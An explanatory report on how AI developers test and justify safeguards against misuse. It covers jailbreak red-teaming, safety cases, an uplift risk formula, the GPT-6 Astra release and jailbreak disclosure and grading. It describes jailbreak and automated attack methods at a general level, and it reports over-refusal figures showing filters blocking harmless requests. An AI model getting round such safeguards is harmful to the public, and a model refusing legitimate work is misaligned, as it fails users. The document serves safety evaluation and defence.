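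| The judge was accurate | Human labels on a sample of verdicts about this system | The judge misses most real successes |
| The deployed system is the tested one | Version records, and tests through ordinary accounts | The developer changes a filter after the test |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of how many people would try, and how much harm they could do | The developer treats a low attack success rate as a low risk |

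Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the first four steps, and its doubts about them are independent. The chance that all four hold is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so the developer can't justify 95% confidence in a bound that depends on all of them.

A successful attack needs much less support. It is enough that the judge was right and that the attacker broke the real system.

The fourth step is difficult for outside testers, who often get a model before its developer has finished it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests versions as close as possible to the ones users will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what an attacker could do after getting past these protections. If the developer changes something before release, it has to either show that the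 change doesn't matter or repeat the test.

An attack success rate cannot establish the fifth step, because it does not measure how many people will attack or what they could do with the answers.

### Official principles for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a procedure for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage rule against malicious cyberattacks, for instance, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent people from using the model for them. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
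2. List the safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

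The institute would like developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publish a redacted version.

Engineers call the justification for a safety claim a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition for AI. The simplest safety case for a model is that it isn't capable of causing the harm in question. Once it is capable, the case has to rest on the safeguards.

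### A worked safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a case of the second kind for a hypothetical assistant. Their top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could add that much harm in only one way, by helping novices along one known route.
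- As long as the safeguards and procedures stay in place, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Most of the argument concerns the middle claim. Before release, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. The attackers must be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, be paid large sums for success, and own no shares in the company.

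The developer then puts these times into what the paper calls an uplift model. Let $a$ be the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The added risk is

$$aD\left[\int p_{\text{safeguarded}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt - \int p_{\text{no assistant}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt\right]$$

In this formula, safeguards add a delay. If a novice would make $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, the same progress takes $r/Q + E(r)$ days, where $E(r)$ is the time spent on evasion.

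Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and each has a 5% chance of success if they persist long enough and none otherwise. Without an assistant, an attempt takes 120 days, and 5% of people persist that long. With an unprotected assistant, it takes 30 days, and 40% persist. With safeguards, people spend another 60 days evading them, so an attempt takes 90 days, and 10% persist. The expected number of successes per year is 0.05 without the assistant, 0.40 with the unprotected one and 0.10 with the safeguarded one. The assistant therefore adds 0.35 successes a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them.

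If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the 60 days fall to almost zero and the added risk rises back towards 0.35. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the red team to keep working after release and to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would. The developer promises to fix any dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit after all the safeguards failed at once, so the one-month deadline was short enough.

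However, the model assumes that novices can't cause large-scale harm in less than two weeks. GAO's investigators got what they called viable attack plans in under 12 working hours. Carrying out such a plan could still take weeks, but a developer couldn't assume that it would. A month is also too slow for harms that need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

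The evidence is also weaker than the argument's structure suggests. Only expert assessment supports the claims that there is just one dangerous route, that the test requests represent it, and that the numbers in the uplift model are cautious. The paper calls the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model's main advantage over a word like "robust" is that a critic can dispute a particular number and recalculate the risk.

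Some companies already argue in this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case about misaligned models into numbered claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient.

### How tests entered the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. At that level, the company's rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

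OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes how the company decided that its safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Staff compiled the threat models and the results of several kinds of test in an internal Safeguards Report. A Safety Advisory Group drew on this report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then made the final decision.

OpenAI tested Astra without its filters on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Astra refused 97.3% of those about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier models. However, half of the attacks came from an attacker program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so it is less likely that Astra refused them merely because it had learned to recognise their source.

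Automated searches attacked the model and its safeguards together. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. The attackers could see the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against new attacks.

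Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. If each organisation counts as one independent campaign, the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 53%. The bound might be much lower if each organisation ran many separate campaigns, but the card doesn't give the number of attackers or hours.

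SecureBio tested for both missed refusals and unnecessary refusals on biology requests. The safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

OpenAI withheld the full Safeguards Report because some details could help attackers, and it shared three detailed scenarios for biological and chemical weapons only with selected outsiders. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they don't explain why the card omits how many hours the outside attackers spent, the cut-offs for calling a jailbreak serious, and any figure for the remaining risk. None of these would help an attacker. The public can see much of the evidence and the final decision, but not how much risk OpenAI considered small enough.

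Other developers' policies also leave this to judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that nine had conditions for halting a deployment and all 12 described some form of oversight.

### GovAI's proposals for comparable reports

In June 2026, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) proposed rules that would make such reports easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, grouped under four principles.

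The first two recommendations concern comparisons between companies. Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, separately for each category of biological risk, along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. They should also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

The third is to report on each major deployment instead of once per model. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing working demonstrations of software flaws, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security defenders. Anthropic would also need to report separately on Fable and Mythos, which still share one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In both cases, a single figure would be wrong for at least one group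 of users.

Under the next two recommendations, developers should specify how safeguard requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological work, even if it stays within the same official capability tier. They should also explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings. The last two would give vetted researchers wider access as models improve, with extra oversight wherever the developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

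GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to combine all three into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A single level would be convenient for regulators, but like any combined score, it would hide the choices about how to weight its parts.

### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak

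A developer that grades its own tests has a reason to be lenient. The launch of Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on the grading. Soon after the release, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak. According to The Decoder, a bypass reported by Amazon then led the US government to restrict the model, which was available worldwide again only after two weeks. Anthropic maintained that this bypass was a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. The company and the government evidently disagreed about how serious it was, and they had no agreed scale for deciding.

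Anthropic and its partners have drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. If the jailbreak gives no advantage over existing tools, the result is 0 whatever the other scores. In one example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which slightly limits how lenient a developer can be.

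In their August 2026 article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that how developers handle outside reports is the larger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only major developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Their programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required a non-disclosure agreement and graded submissions by a rubric that participants couldn't see. Anthropic's agreement also covered jailbreaks the company had already fixed. Its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no such agreement, but it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak and received only an automatic reply.

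The case for secrecy is still strong because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers shouldn't post a powerful one on social media. They want agreements that keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers would also be free to tell governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year round and share jailbreak data with one another.

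Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish figures on how long fixes took. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

It is harder to decide when a jailbreak is fixed and safe to describe than when a software flaw is. A patch can remove a software flaw completely, but a filter may block one wording of a jailbreak and miss the next. Google has argued that jailbreak fixes need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

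Developers don't need to grade their own test results to keep jailbreaks secret. An outside expert can read a jailbreak in confidence, apply a public rubric and publish only the grade. Developers already show confidential material to testers such as SecureBio, so they could let outsiders grade the results as well.

### When to test again

A safety claim doesn't carry over to a new model, even if the wrapper stays the same. The developer has to recalibrate the filters, check the judge on the new model's answers and run fresh attacks. Even models in the same family can get different results. Astra refused 97.3% of the biology jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, refused 85.8% of the same set.

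A new filter needs to be tested both for missing harmful content and for blocking legitimate work. When Anthropic found that Fable 5's biology filter was blocking too much legitimate work, it rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and verified that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content while allowing more benign uses. This check is necessary, but only a new round of adaptive attacks would test whether attackers can get past the filter by disguising harmful requests as one of the newly permitted uses.

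After a newly reported attack, the developer should first reproduce it on the current system, then fix the weakness and try many variations of the attack. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases". Establishing such a figure with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent attempts, all of them blocked. Even then, the figure applies only to that technique, and the developer also has to measure how many more harmless requests the fix blocks. The developer then adds the attack to its regression tests, the old attacks it reruns after every update. OpenAI ran such tests on Astra and found no material regressions, though they cover only old attacks.

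A safety claim can go out of date even if the system hasn't changed, because attackers share methods and get better tools. Developers therefore need to give the claim a fixed expiry date or test the system continuously. METR compared 12 companies' policies, and nine of them dealt with when or how often to evaluate a model.
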